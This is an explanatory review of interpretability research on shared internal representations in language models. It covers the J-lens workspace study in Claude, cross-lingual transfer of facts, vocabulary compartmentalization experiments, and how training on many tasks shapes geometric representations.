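In another experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named its language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" throughout the accompanying question. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" became "Bonjour". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the passage. The pattern held across eight passages.

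"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, including those where the edit had no effect. The J-space therefore contained the variable in every case, but the model used it in only some of the tasks. Because the edit covered only the question, the model could in principle have continued the passage by using unedited J-space content at the passage's tokens. But those tokens were just as available when the model had to name the language, and in that task it followed the edit.

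A model that continues text with lines of a fixed width has to keep track of how many characters it has written. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no such number appeared in the J-lens. An edit that replaced any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line breaks, as expected if the J-space contained no count to replace. The edit did change the model's answers to questions about the count. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46 without the edit and 65 with it. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered F without the edit and S with it. These results show that the model has a usable count outside the J-space and can bring the number into the J-space when a question requires it.

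Information may not travel as readily in the other direction. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python. This raised "python" in the J-lens, but barely changed the output of a probe for the code's real language with the J-space part removed. Across this and three similar tests, the instruction shifted such probes by no more than about one standard deviation, while text that really had the property shifted them by three to six. This is only weak evidence that the J-space cannot update other representations, because it is useful for a model to keep representing the code's real language while imagining another. But it does show that the J-space and other representations can encode conflicting properties for the same text.

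### How much the J-space holds

The J-space is small. In the middle layers, a typical activation contains about 25 J-lens vectors at above-chance strength, and together they never explain more than 10% of its variance beyond what random directions would. These vectors represent even fewer separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at once across the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared after the model had read only the first few. Many vectors were apparently encoding the single idea "animals". The animal words disappeared within a few words after the list switched to colours.

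The J-space is large enough to carry results from one sub-model to another, but probably too small to hold the sub-models themselves. A sub-model of an Othello board, for example, has to track the state of each of 64 squares.

To find out which abilities depend on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token through a band of layers. They spared directions for words that the unaltered model was about to say, so that the test would not simply block its answers. On ordinary text, most next-word predictions stayed the same. On two-step questions, accuracy fell from almost perfect to nearly zero when the band was widest. They then tested 14 tasks:

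| Effect of removing J-space content | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Falls well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, two-step questions, translation, writing sonnets |
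| Depends on written working | School maths problems, which suffer much less when the model writes out its steps than when it answers directly |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can parse and classify text without the J-space but needs it to form and work with abstract descriptions of the context. The maths result fits this, because a model that writes down its intermediate steps does not have to hold them internally.

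The table also fits a more modest explanation, that the edit may have damaged the model's preparation of its output as well as its reasoning. In all five unaffected tasks, the model chooses among given options, applies a label or copies from the text. In the seven most affected, it has to generate its own wording. Trivia questions and MMLU both depend heavily on recalled facts, but performance collapsed only on trivia, which requires open answers. The edit spares the words the model is about to output, but this protects only the next token, not a word prepared for later use in a summary or a sonnet.

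A single concept's J-space vector can also matter for one operation and not another. In one test, the prompt described a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. After the "France" vector was removed from the early layers of the J-space's range, the model could still name France. But when told to name a different country, it wrongly said France about five times as often as before.

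### Why training might produce shared directions

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the Othello study that found a linear representation of the board. He gave an argument for why a network should develop something like the J-space.

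Earlier research indicates that when a model processes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it combines the two names at "Jordan" and retrieves several facts about him, such as basketball and Chicago. At that point, the text hasn't yet shown which facts will be needed. Many later operations might use "basketball", and the names of many other players should produce it too. It is more efficient for all of them to use the same direction for basketball than for each pair of name and operation to have its own encoding, much as programmers give the parts of a large program a standard interface.

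Any direction could in principle serve as the common one, but the operations have to converge on it over many training updates. Nanda suggests that they would naturally converge on the direction for saying the word, because training keeps reinforcing it across different texts. He adds that a concept doesn't need the common direction if only one circuit ever writes it and only one ever reads it. The character count that controls line breaks might be an example, although other operations can evidently obtain the count when the model is asked for it.

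The network's weights provide some evidence that many components read and write J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each MLP block responds to a given direction. In the middle layers, the blocks amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions. They did not amplify the directions that individual neurons write to any more than random ones. The researchers also found a small group of attention heads that copy J-lens vectors from one token to another. When they disabled these heads, 67% of the top 25 words in the J-lens stayed in the top 25 in the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they disabled the same number of random heads. The model's next-word prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

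In another invited commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness and moral status in AI, urge caution about these measurements. They point out that the J-lens picks out vectors that can influence future words, so these vectors should be expected to have large internal effects, though each vector could produce them in its own way. The attention heads' scores are averages, so they are also compatible with each head copying only a fragment of the J-space.

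### A partial replication

Nanda and two students built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 text samples. He considers the core claims replicated and the evidence for a space that holds intermediate variables overwhelming, though the individual results varied a good deal. Swaps only weakly changed what the model reported thinking of. Tests with questions in several languages and with misspelled words worked. The layers again fell into bands, though less cleanly than in Claude, with two or three overlapping bands where the original study found one. Tests on arithmetic and planned rhymes failed, which he says could be due to mistakes in the experiments or to a less capable model.

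The results from the two-step questions are the hardest to reconcile with a common format. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect in Qwen, but swapping the final answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might not need two steps. It could recognise a general "Frenchness" and a request for a capital, and combine them to get Paris. "France" would then be related to the answer without being a step towards it. The timing test counts against this explanation in Claude, but the question remains open in Qwen. Nanda's team did not report a version of the France-to-China test, so the evidence that one edit changes several kinds of answer still comes from Anthropic's own models.

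Nanda is also unconvinced by some of the more detailed claims about the structure of the J-space. He thinks they may have other explanations or may not hold in other models. He thinks the J-lens is a useful approximation of the model's working memory that will miss some concepts and show others that are not there.

### One format or many readable concepts?

Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence that a language model has a set of representations that it can report and use flexibly. They find only suggestive evidence for the stronger claim that these representations form a unified stream, with common mechanisms that control what enters it and how its contents affect the rest of the network. For example, concepts useful for arithmetic and concepts useful for creative writing could enter the J-space by different mechanisms, affect later layers differently, and have little influence on one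 another. The lens would still find both, because both are connected to words.

This distinction matters for the idea of a model of models because a standard way to encode France, spiders and the number 42 lets operations exchange results but does not ensure that the results agree. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-lens treats the workspace as a flat collection of concepts. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, the readout does not show how the model relates them. The researchers also can't explain what causes a concept to enter the J-space or predict whether a given task will use that space.

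Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, welcomed the parallels but listed several that were missing. Their theory predicts dedicated neurons with long-range connections, whereas the J-space uses the same units that carry everything else. Signals in the brain circulate and sustain themselves, but a transformer passes them through its layers in one direction. They also noted that an item should enter a workspace all at once or not at all, which the first draft had not shown. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment in which they blended the input vectors of two country names. In early layers, the activation reflected the mixture in proportion. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it was close to one country or the other. A sharp choice like this could help keep operations consistent, because all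 later layers would receive the same interpretation of an ambiguous word.

Gurnee and colleagues also say they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of self-contained, specialised modules. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* relays a stronger criticism from Erik Hoel, who argues that they drop most of the requirements for a workspace except those that naturally accompany the ability to report something. He also objects that the logit lens already finds much of the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues concede this, but it hardly counts against a common format, since two methods that treat the later layers differently both detect much of the same structure.

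Limits of the lens may explain some of the apparent gaps in the common format. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it shows "blackmail" as "black" and cannot represent "Tchaikovsky" at all. The researchers made a second lens from average activations just before a chosen word. When they used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the answer changed from Russian to German. In a larger test, the original lens did much worse on concepts that take several tokens to spell, while the second did about equally well at every length. The common format is therefore probably larger than the J-space, and some of the swaps for animals and numbers may have failed because of poor vectors rather than separate representations.

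The evidence for separate routes would remain even with a better lens, because the language experiment used a concept that the J-lens could already read and edit. Its results fit a network in which many operations exchange concepts in a common format, while well-practised ones, such as continuing a text in its own language, get the same information in other ways. After the edit, the model gave French as the passage's language but would still have continued the passage in Spanish, and nothing in the network corrected the mismatch.

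## Do different languages and text formats draw on the same stored knowledge?

A large language model's training text contains the same facts in many forms. A physicist's birthplace may appear in English, in Persian, in an encyclopedia entry and in the answer to a quiz question. If the model uses one store of facts for every form, learning the birthplace from any of them should be enough to answer in all the others. If it stores the fact separately for each form, it has to learn the birthplace several times, and the copies can be inconsistent.

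The answer may differ for concepts and facts. A model could encode the concept of a physicist the same way in English and Persian, yet retrieve a particular physicist's birthplace only when the name is in English. So far, the evidence is much stronger for shared concepts than for shared facts.

### Concepts shared between languages

Anthropic's 2025 circuit study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found evidence that the model represents some concepts the same way across languages. When the model gave the opposite of "small" in several languages, it used features for "small", "opposite" and "large" that were common to those languages. Haiku also shared features between languages more than a smaller model did.

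In a preliminary follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) counted the features active in both the English and French versions of a text, as a share of those active in either. This overlap grew with the length of the text. When they compared paired paragraphs sentence by sentence, translations overlapped more in their last sentences than in their first, while unrelated sentences showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that the growth was not just an artefact, for instance of features that track position in a text regardless of its meaning. The model therefore seems to build a fuller shared representation as it processes more text, so tests with very short prompts may underestimate sharing.

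*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) extends the idea beyond language. It is named after a neuroscience theory in which a central hub combines information from brain regions that specialise in different kinds of input. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages had similar activations in a model's middle layers, and models that process images or audio behaved similarly. The paper's interventions are better evidence of a common code than this similarity, because edits based on English steered the model's output as expected even when the input was in another language. The grammaticality probes described earlier gave more mixed results.

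Programming languages offer a cleaner comparison, because their grammars define exactly which constructs exist. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared Python and Rust in two code models of about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. For each construct, such as a loop, Wilam found the neurons that were active for every prompt in a varied set containing it, then excluded those also active when its keyword merely appeared in a comment, a string or a variable name. Seven pairs of constructs play equivalent roles in the two languages. If an overlap of more than 10% counts as sharing, DeepSeek-Coder shared neurons for all seven pairs and Qwen2.5-Coder for six. The exception was function definitions, which start with "def" in Python and "fn" in Rust.

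The average overlap was 39% in DeepSeek and 20% in Qwen, so the amount of sharing depends on the model even when the languages and constructs are the same. Wilam's test of whether such neurons affect the output covered only Python in Qwen, so the overlap doesn't show that the shared neurons have the same function in both languages. The edits that Christensen and colleagues transferred between programming languages are stronger evidence of shared use.

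### Is the common code English?

Researchers disagree about how this common code relates to English, which dominates most training data. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) argues that models work in a space centred on their main training language, rather than in a space that is neutral between languages or a different space for each input language.

Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) used this method to show that Llama-2's internal activations were closer to the English version of the next word than to the correct word in the language of the prompt. The paper takes a view between the first two positions, proposing that the model works with concepts rather than English words, but that the concepts are biased towards English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* goes further and concludes that, whatever the input or output language,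 models use a space close to English to choose words that carry meaning, though not other words. Of the models tested, Gemma was the most centred on English and Aya the least.

The logit lens can't easily settle the dispute, because it can only display words from the model's vocabulary. Even a language-neutral concept would appear as a word in some language, most likely English if the model has mostly learned to produce English. A better test would use concepts that English divides differently from other languages, and check whether the model's internal distinctions match the English ones.

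The third possibility, separate spaces, matters most for the question of unity, because a neutral code and an English-centred one would both be shared across languages. One result counts against separate spaces. When researchers blended the representations of a fact expressed in two languages, the answer stayed correct and only its language changed. But such a test covers only facts that the model can already express in both languages, so it does not show whether a fact learned in one language becomes available in the other.

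### Facts learned in one language

*ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests this with facts that probably appeared in only one language in a model's training data. The researchers wrote 384 questions about Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, then translated each question into the other 11. One of the German articles is about Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The transfer score measures how often a model that answers a question correctly in the original language also answers it correctly in another. The best models at the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, scored 67% and 65%.

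Gemini 2.0 Pro's scores for language pairs ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese to Japanese to 100% for German to Indonesian. German and Indonesian are unrelated but both use the Latin alphabet, and transfer was generally better between languages with the same script. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from raised its transfer score from 62% to 70%, and giving it the title of the article raised the score to 76%. The model had evidently stored some of the facts that it failed to recall from the translated question alone.

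Newer models do somewhat better. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, report transfer scores of 78% for Gemini 3 Flash and 67% for Claude Opus 4.7. They also argue that the score doesn't separate poor transfer from general uncertainty. If a model answers a question correctly half the time in each of two languages, it does equally well in both, but only half of its correct answers in the first will coincide with a correct answer in the second.

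Bajpai and colleagues instead asked each question ten times in each language. Their score is roughly the success rate in the other languages as a percentage of the success rate in the original. Gemini 3 Flash scored 85 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74, so correcting for uncertainty narrows the gap between languages but does not remove it. On school maths problems, the same two models scored 99.6 and 97. Across all the models tested, the average score for facts was 79 when the languages shared a script and 62 when they did not, but script made hardly any difference for maths. Methods of reasoning therefore seem to carry over between languages more completely than individual facts do.

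Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, question whether the failures are evidence of separate stores. One of their example questions, drawn from a Hindi source, is when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded. The correct answer is 1992. If a model could not retrieve this fact when asked in Hebrew, its answers should be guesses unrelated to 1992, whereas if it could retrieve the fact but with less confidence, they should scatter around 1992.

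Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers per question and language from five models, including GPT-5, and compared the averages. For about 90% of Goldman and colleagues' questions, the average answers in the original language and in the others were as close to each other as correct answers in different languages usually are. Combining several answers also raised transfer scores by up to 12 percentage points. These results make it unlikely that each language has a completely separate store of knowledge, but the connection between a name and a fact could still work less reliably in some languages. The comparison may also overstate how much knowledge the languages share, because plausible guesses can average out near the right answer. Someone who knows only that an organisation is fairly modern might guess dates whose average is close to 1992.

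All of these studies have to assume which facts appeared in the training data for each language. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled this directly in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English text and continued its training on Persian text stripped of every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts. The model then had to choose the right answer from five plausible ones.

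| Further training | Accuracy in Persian on facts the model got right in English |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Persian text without the subjects | 39.9% |
| Persian text without sentences that contain both subject and answer | 48.9% |
| Full Persian text | 59.7% |

Some knowledge transferred from English to Persian, but the gain was only about two fifths of the gain from the full Persian text. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text did not reduce accuracy, so the loss of the facts must explain the difference. The third row shows that a model can easily pick up a fact from the surrounding text, even when no single sentence states it. Transfer was best for subjects that appeared often in the English text, but accuracy on those was still about 51%, compared with 82% after training on the full Persian text.

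The deletions also removed the subjects' names in Persian script, so the model had to connect an unfamiliar spelling with what it had learned in English. But replacing the deleted sentences with neutral ones that contained the names lowered accuracy to 35.6%. The experiment used one small model and one difficult pair of languages, so the effect's size may differ in the largest models.

### Facts that depend on how the question is asked

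Recall can also fail within a single language. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the passage that precedes it in the original article. They counted it as known if the model could answer four questions about it without the passage. Two questions asked for the fact in the same direction as the article, such as where Oasis played its first show, and two asked in reverse, such as which band played its first show at that club.

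The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. But they failed to recall 26–34% of them when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% when they could write out their reasoning first.

The definitions make this gap look larger, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after success on all four questions. The passage may also provide clues. But the effect of reasoning suggests that many of the missing facts were in the models. In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, and only 5–20% of those that were not encoded. Removing the original passage and reversing the question mattered, but ordinary rewording made no significant difference to performance.

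An earlier experiment showed an extreme form of the second problem. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" failed to learn that "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they fine-tuned models on facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. When they gave a model the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

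Newer models show a much smaller gap on real facts. GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about facts it had encoded. Reasoning reduced the difference from nine percentage points to two. When the models could choose from a list of answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble producing it in reverse.

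Even so, the original problem may remain. Well-known facts often appear on the web in both directions, whereas Berglund and colleagues' invented facts appeared in only one. GPT-5 may do well on reverse questions partly because its training data included many of the reversed statements.

### Identical text in separate vocabularies

Real languages differ in grammar, spelling and subject matter, which makes it hard to tell how much a model could have shared between them. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, removed these differences by giving a model *c* copies of the same vocabulary. If the original has *V* tokens, token *t* in copy *j* becomes number *jV* + *t*, where *j* runs from 0 to *c* − 1. A sentence in one copy therefore has no tokens in common with the same sentence in another.

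A model could learn English *c* separate times, which Howe and Wingate call compartmentalization. It would be more efficient to learn English once and also learn which tokens correspond. Compartmentalization can be partial or complete.

They trained models of six sizes, from about 1 million to 1 billion parameters, on ordinary English web text divided equally among the copies. Learning slowed as the number of copies increased. A model with 41.9 million parameters needed 5.0 times as many training steps with eight copies as with one to reach the same prediction error. If the copies had shared nothing, it would have needed about eight times as many, because each copy received an eighth of the text, or more if the model ran short of capacity. The final error also increased with the number of copies, so longer training did not close the gap. When the second vocabulary contained random tokens,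 the model learned English as well as it did alone. The slower learning and higher error therefore come from learning the structure of a second language, even though that structure is identical to the first language's.

Two further experiments showed that the models could have avoided this disadvantage. In the first, each token started with the same vector in every copy of the vocabulary, although training could then change the copies independently. These models learned as quickly as models with a single vocabulary throughout training. In the second, Howe and Wingate took a fully trained model with one vocabulary, duplicated its token vectors, and continued training on several copies. After a brief disruption, it performed as well as before in all of them. A unified solution therefore exists and is stable once a model has it, but ordinary training from random vectors does not produce it.

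A model's ability to translate between two forms is weak evidence that it stores their common content only once. Howe and Wingate added examples that gave a text in one vocabulary and then the same text in another. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but in a model with 14.7 million parameters, the paired examples did almost nothing to reduce compartmentalization until there were eight vocabularies. In the billion-parameter model with eight vocabularies, pairing a quarter of the data was not enough, but pairing half of it produced a clear improvement. With two vocabularies, more pairs made the results slightly worse.

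Other interventions had thresholds too. With stronger weight decay, a penalty that pushes parameters towards zero, paired data began to help at six vocabularies instead of eight, provided that pairs made up three quarters of the data. Howe and Wingate also tried rewarding the model directly for giving the same text similar middle-layer activations in different vocabularies. This removed over 80% of the extra error with six or eight vocabularies, about 26% with four, and none with two. They have no firm explanation for this pattern. Models might plausibly unify the copies only when storing them separately becomes difficult enough, but the experiments do not test this.

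### A baseline for real languages and formats

Howe and Wingate also used separate vocabularies to measure sharing in more natural data. They compared three models of the same size. The first learned from only one form of the data, such as English. The second learned from two forms, such as English and Chinese, with a single vocabulary for both, as is usual. The third learned from the same two forms but with a separate vocabulary for each.

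The first model shows how well a model can perform when all its capacity goes to one form, and the third shows how well it performs when the vocabularies don't help it connect the two. If the second model performs almost as well as the first, the forms share a good deal. If its performance is close to the third's, they share little, and if it is worse than the third's, they interfere with each other.

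Howe and Wingate applied this test to English and Chinese Wikipedia, using models with 87 million to 620 million parameters. Ordinary bilingual training performed much more like training with separate vocabularies than like training on English alone, and its small advantage over separate vocabularies shrank as training continued. This suggests that small models share little between the two languages early in training. The runs were short, especially for the larger models, so Howe and Wingate make no claim about fully trained or bigger models.

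The results for text formats were more striking. Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 people and presented the facts about each in two formats, short biographies and single questions with answers. They then measured how well models with 35 million parameters could complete the biographies:

| Training data | Facts recalled in biographies |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, separate vocabularies | 51.5% |
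| Both formats, common vocabulary | 18.8% |

Seeing the same facts in a second format made recall in the first format worse, and recall was worst when the formats used the same tokens. The models trained on questions answered nearly all of them correctly, so they seem to have used their limited capacity for the easier format. Howe and Wingate chose the number of people so that a model of this size could not easily memorise everything. A larger model might have enough capacity to recall the facts in both formats.

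Howe and Wingate suggest that compartmentalization could help explain the recall failures that Goldman's and Calderon's groups found in much larger models, but this is still a hypothesis. Howe and Wingate's models have at most about a billion parameters. They tested the biographies with three random starting points, but most of their other results come from single runs. Their separate vocabularies are also a deliberate worst case, because real languages often share names, numbers and punctuation.

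### When languages unify or separate

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, studied how separation between languages develops during training. They trained transformers with only about 2 million parameters on invented facts about when and where people were born and died. Their two "languages" were sets of sentence templates with no words in common, although names, cities and years looked the same in both. Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. The models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%.

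Models that later succeeded represented the same fact similarly in both languages from an early stage, while those that later failed went through an early phase in which activations depended more on a sentence's language than on the fact it expressed. A score comparing similarity between languages with similarity within them correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language.

Blum and colleagues trace the separation to two properties of the data. The first is how well the language of a text predicts the answer. Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so recognising Spanish helps a model guess a birthplace before it has learned any individual facts. Transfer improved when the researchers added new facts that evened out how often each answer appeared in the two languages, and got worse when they added the same facts in a way that widened the differences.

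The second property is how easy the languages are to tell apart. Some models read text one character at a time, with either both languages in lower case or one in capitals. Transfer was better when both were in lower case. Neither ten times as many facts nor ten times as much training helped.

This may explain the effect of script in much larger models, since a distinctive alphabet identifies a language immediately. Four recent open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters tended to answer factual questions more consistently in languages that shared more tokens with English, with an average correlation of 0.69. Shared tokens may not be the cause, however, because languages that have many tokens in common tend to be alike in other ways too.

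In the experiments with separate vocabularies, each copy contained the same kind of text, so recognising the copy gave no information about the content, yet the models still separated them. Models may separate two forms that have no tokens in common simply because they are easy to tell apart. In Blum and colleagues' data, the two languages shared names, cities and years, and giving every copy of a token the same starting vector creates a similar connection. In both cases, small models learned a shared representation when the forms were connected from the beginning of training.

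## Does training on many tasks merge their representations?

Howe and Wingate, and Blum and colleagues, found that small models learned shared representations when names or starting vectors connected two forms of text from the beginning of training. The number of tasks might also matter. A network that answers only one kind of question about cities can arrange its representations of them to suit that question, but a network that has to answer seven kinds may need an arrangement that works for all of them.

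### Fewer solutions, but not necessarily shared ones

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) describes a Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, which holds that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so more general models should have fewer possible solutions. The paper relates this to Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, that an easy goal has many solutions and a hard one relatively few. It also argues that predicting text amounts to training on a diverse set of tasks, in which case the hypothesis applies to language models.

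A network that answers questions about both distance and direction needs a representation that can support both. The set of such representations can't be larger than the set that can support either kind of question alone. Each further task can rule out candidates but never add any. If few candidates remain, separately trained networks should end up more alike.

But a network with two separate maps, one for distances and one for directions, can also do both tasks. It would be ruled out only if the network lacked room for both maps. In Park's city networks, a position on the map takes two numbers, so seven separate maps would need only 14 of the residual stream's 128 dimensions, although learning every city seven times would also use up parameters.

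The hypothesis also leaves open which of the remaining solutions training will find. In Howe and Wingate's experiments with duplicated vocabularies, a unified solution existed and was stable, but ordinary training did not reach it. Predicting that the tasks' representations will merge requires a further premise, such as a shortage of capacity or a tendency of training to reuse what a network has already learned.

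### Seven tasks about one hidden map

Park tested the hypothesis in a world simple enough to control. He projected the 5,075 cities onto a flat map and gave each a random number as its identifier, so the identifiers contain no geographic information. A small transformer with six layers reads each question one character at a time. The seven tasks ask for:

- the distance between two cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
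- the angle that three cities form
- the area of a triangle of cities
- the perimeter of a shape with cities as its corners
- whether a city lies inside the area that other cities enclose
- whether two lines between cities cross.

Park first trained a separate network on each task. In six of the seven, probes recovered the coordinates almost perfectly (*R*² close to 1), but the arrangements of cities differed. Angle questions produced a two-dimensional sheet, for example, and the task about enclosed areas produced a diffuse cloud. The CKA between networks for different tasks was as low as 0.48, and the distance network was generally the least similar to the others. Even networks that learned the same task from different random starting points could differ considerably, so needing the coordinates did not fully determine how a network arranged them.

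The seventh network, for crossing lines, failed to learn its task, but crossing became learnable when Park paired it with any other task. He suggests that the other task supplies coordinates that the crossing task can use. If so, the crossing task relies on a representation that the other task helped to build, though the other task might also have helped training in some other way.

Networks trained on two tasks were much more alike than networks trained on one. Among the seven pairs of tasks that Park compared in detail, every CKA score between networks trained on different pairs was above 0.84. To check that shared tasks did not explain this, he also compared only networks with no task in common, such as one trained on distances and areas and another on directions and angles. Their average CKA rose sharply when the number of tasks went from one to two, then levelled off at about 0.85 in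 the last three layers. In the third layer, adding a third task raised it further.

These scores are well above chance. Park compared roughly 4,500 cities using 256 numbers for each, and unrelated random activations of that size would score about 0.05. The identifiers alone do not produce high scores, because the failed crossing network received the same identifiers as the others and its similarity to them was near zero.

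Every network was trained on 42 million examples, counting repeats, and the successful single-task networks were also highly accurate. Park therefore attributes the convergence to the variety of tasks. But his design does not fully separate variety from the amount of distinct data, because each task had its own million distinct examples, so a network trained on two tasks had twice as many as a network trained on one.

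When Park trained one network on all seven tasks, a plot of its activations along their main directions of variation looked like a map of the world. In the single-task networks, finding the coordinates required a probe. Park does not know why they dominated the activations of the seven-task network.

CKA between networks can't show whether tasks share a map inside one network. Park's check on his own measurements is more informative. He recorded each city's activations after a short prompt naming a task, and found that changing the task had a negligible effect on them. This suggests that the network uses a common code for cities across tasks. But he took these recordings just after the network had read the first city, before it could compute an answer. He also did not edit a city's represented position to test whether the answers to several tasks would change together.

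### New cities that only one task can use

Park then used his 100 invented cities, which he called Atlantis, to test whether the seven-task network would also use its map to learn about new places. He fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100,000 questions of one type, each involving at least one new city. He added 20,000 of the original questions to prevent forgetting, and 256 questions per task about familiar cities.

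Each new city appeared in at least 1,000 questions on average. On a flat map, the distances to three known cities that are not in a line fix a position, so the distance questions contained all the information needed for the other tasks. Even so, training on distance questions made the new cities usable only for distances, although training on angle questions did carry over to other tasks.

Park scored improvement from 0 (no change) to 1 (answers about Atlantis as good as those about familiar cities). He used a logarithmic scale for numerical tasks, so if the error was 1,000 for Atlantis before fine-tuning and 10 for familiar cities, reducing the Atlantis error to 100 would score 0.5.

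These scores partly tracked the CKA between the original single-task networks. Teaching the seven-task network about Atlantis through task X tended to help it more with task Y when a network trained only on X and one trained only on Y had similar geometries. Park found this puzzling because the seven-task network had its own map. If every task both read and updated that map, the geometry each task produces alone should not matter.

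He next fine-tuned the network on all 21 pairs of tasks. He expected training on a pair to help with every task as much as training on the better of its two members alone. The pairs that consistently did worse than he expected all included the distance task. Adding distance questions therefore interfered with what the network would have learned from the other task.

To find where the network represented the new Atlantis cities, Park trained a probe on 4,000 original cities and applied it to the new ones. The probe placed them fairly close to their true positions after fine-tuning on angles and directions, but failed completely after fine-tuning on distances and perimeters. Overall, position errors were nearly ten times as large when the pair of fine-tuning tasks included distance.

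A network that learned about Atlantis from the start of training placed it as accurately as any other city, so the location of Atlantis was not the problem. Combinations with distance still did worse in a wider network with about four times as many parameters, so the problem was not simply that the network was too small.

Park concludes that a network can use a shared representation to answer questions without using it to learn. When the network answers a question, it runs forward through its layers, and all seven tasks may use the same map. During training, the algorithm works backward from the error to determine how to change each weight, and those changes need not move the new city on the shared map. They could instead encode the city in directions that affect only distance answers, which Park calls "hidden spaces". That would explain why the distance answers improved while the map probe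 and the other tasks failed.

The hidden spaces remain a hypothesis, because Park inferred them from these failures and did not isolate them. He also considers whether the original representations might already be fractured, or split into poorly connected pieces, despite looking orderly. He calls his evidence correlational and does not claim that making a task's geometry more typical would improve learning. He used small transformers of a single architecture and identified only one divergent task, distance, so only one example supports the general rule that divergent tasks do harm.

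### Parts that tasks can recombine

All of Park's tasks concern the same objects. Otherwise different tasks can also share a step, such as remembering a direction. Neuroscientists have studied such tasks in recurrent networks, whose units feed their activity back into one another over time. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained single recurrent networks on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo explain in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024) that Yang's group found clusters of units that served particular computations. Disabling one cluster impaired the tasks that needed its computation but not others.

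Driscoll and colleagues looked for the mechanism in networks with 15 such tasks. Leaving out noise, the network's state *h*, which lists the activity of every unit, changes according to

*τ* d*h*/d*t* = −*h* + *σ*(*Wh* + *Vu* + *b*).

Here *u* is the input, including a signal for the current task; *W* and *V* are connection weights; *b* is an offset; *σ* is the function that turns a unit's total input into activity; and *τ* sets the speed. A fixed point is a state at which the right-hand side is zero, so the network stays there until its input changes. If stable fixed points form a ring, the network's position on the ring can store an angle. Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable patterns of activity dynamical motifs.

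In one task, the network sees a direction, waits, and responds in that direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction. To test whether both tasks used the same ring of fixed points, the researchers blended one task signal into the other in small steps and tracked the fixed points. The ring moved smoothly without breaking up, which they took as evidence of a single shared structure. Earlier, while the stimulus was present, different fixed points in each task steered the network towards the correct response direction.

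Sharing depended on what the tasks had in common. Two tasks, responding immediately towards a stimulus and responding away from it after a delay, showed no common fixed point during the stimulus period. A few tasks had motifs that no others seemed to use. The method provides better evidence for sharing than for separation, because a break along one route between two task signals does not rule out a smooth route elsewhere.

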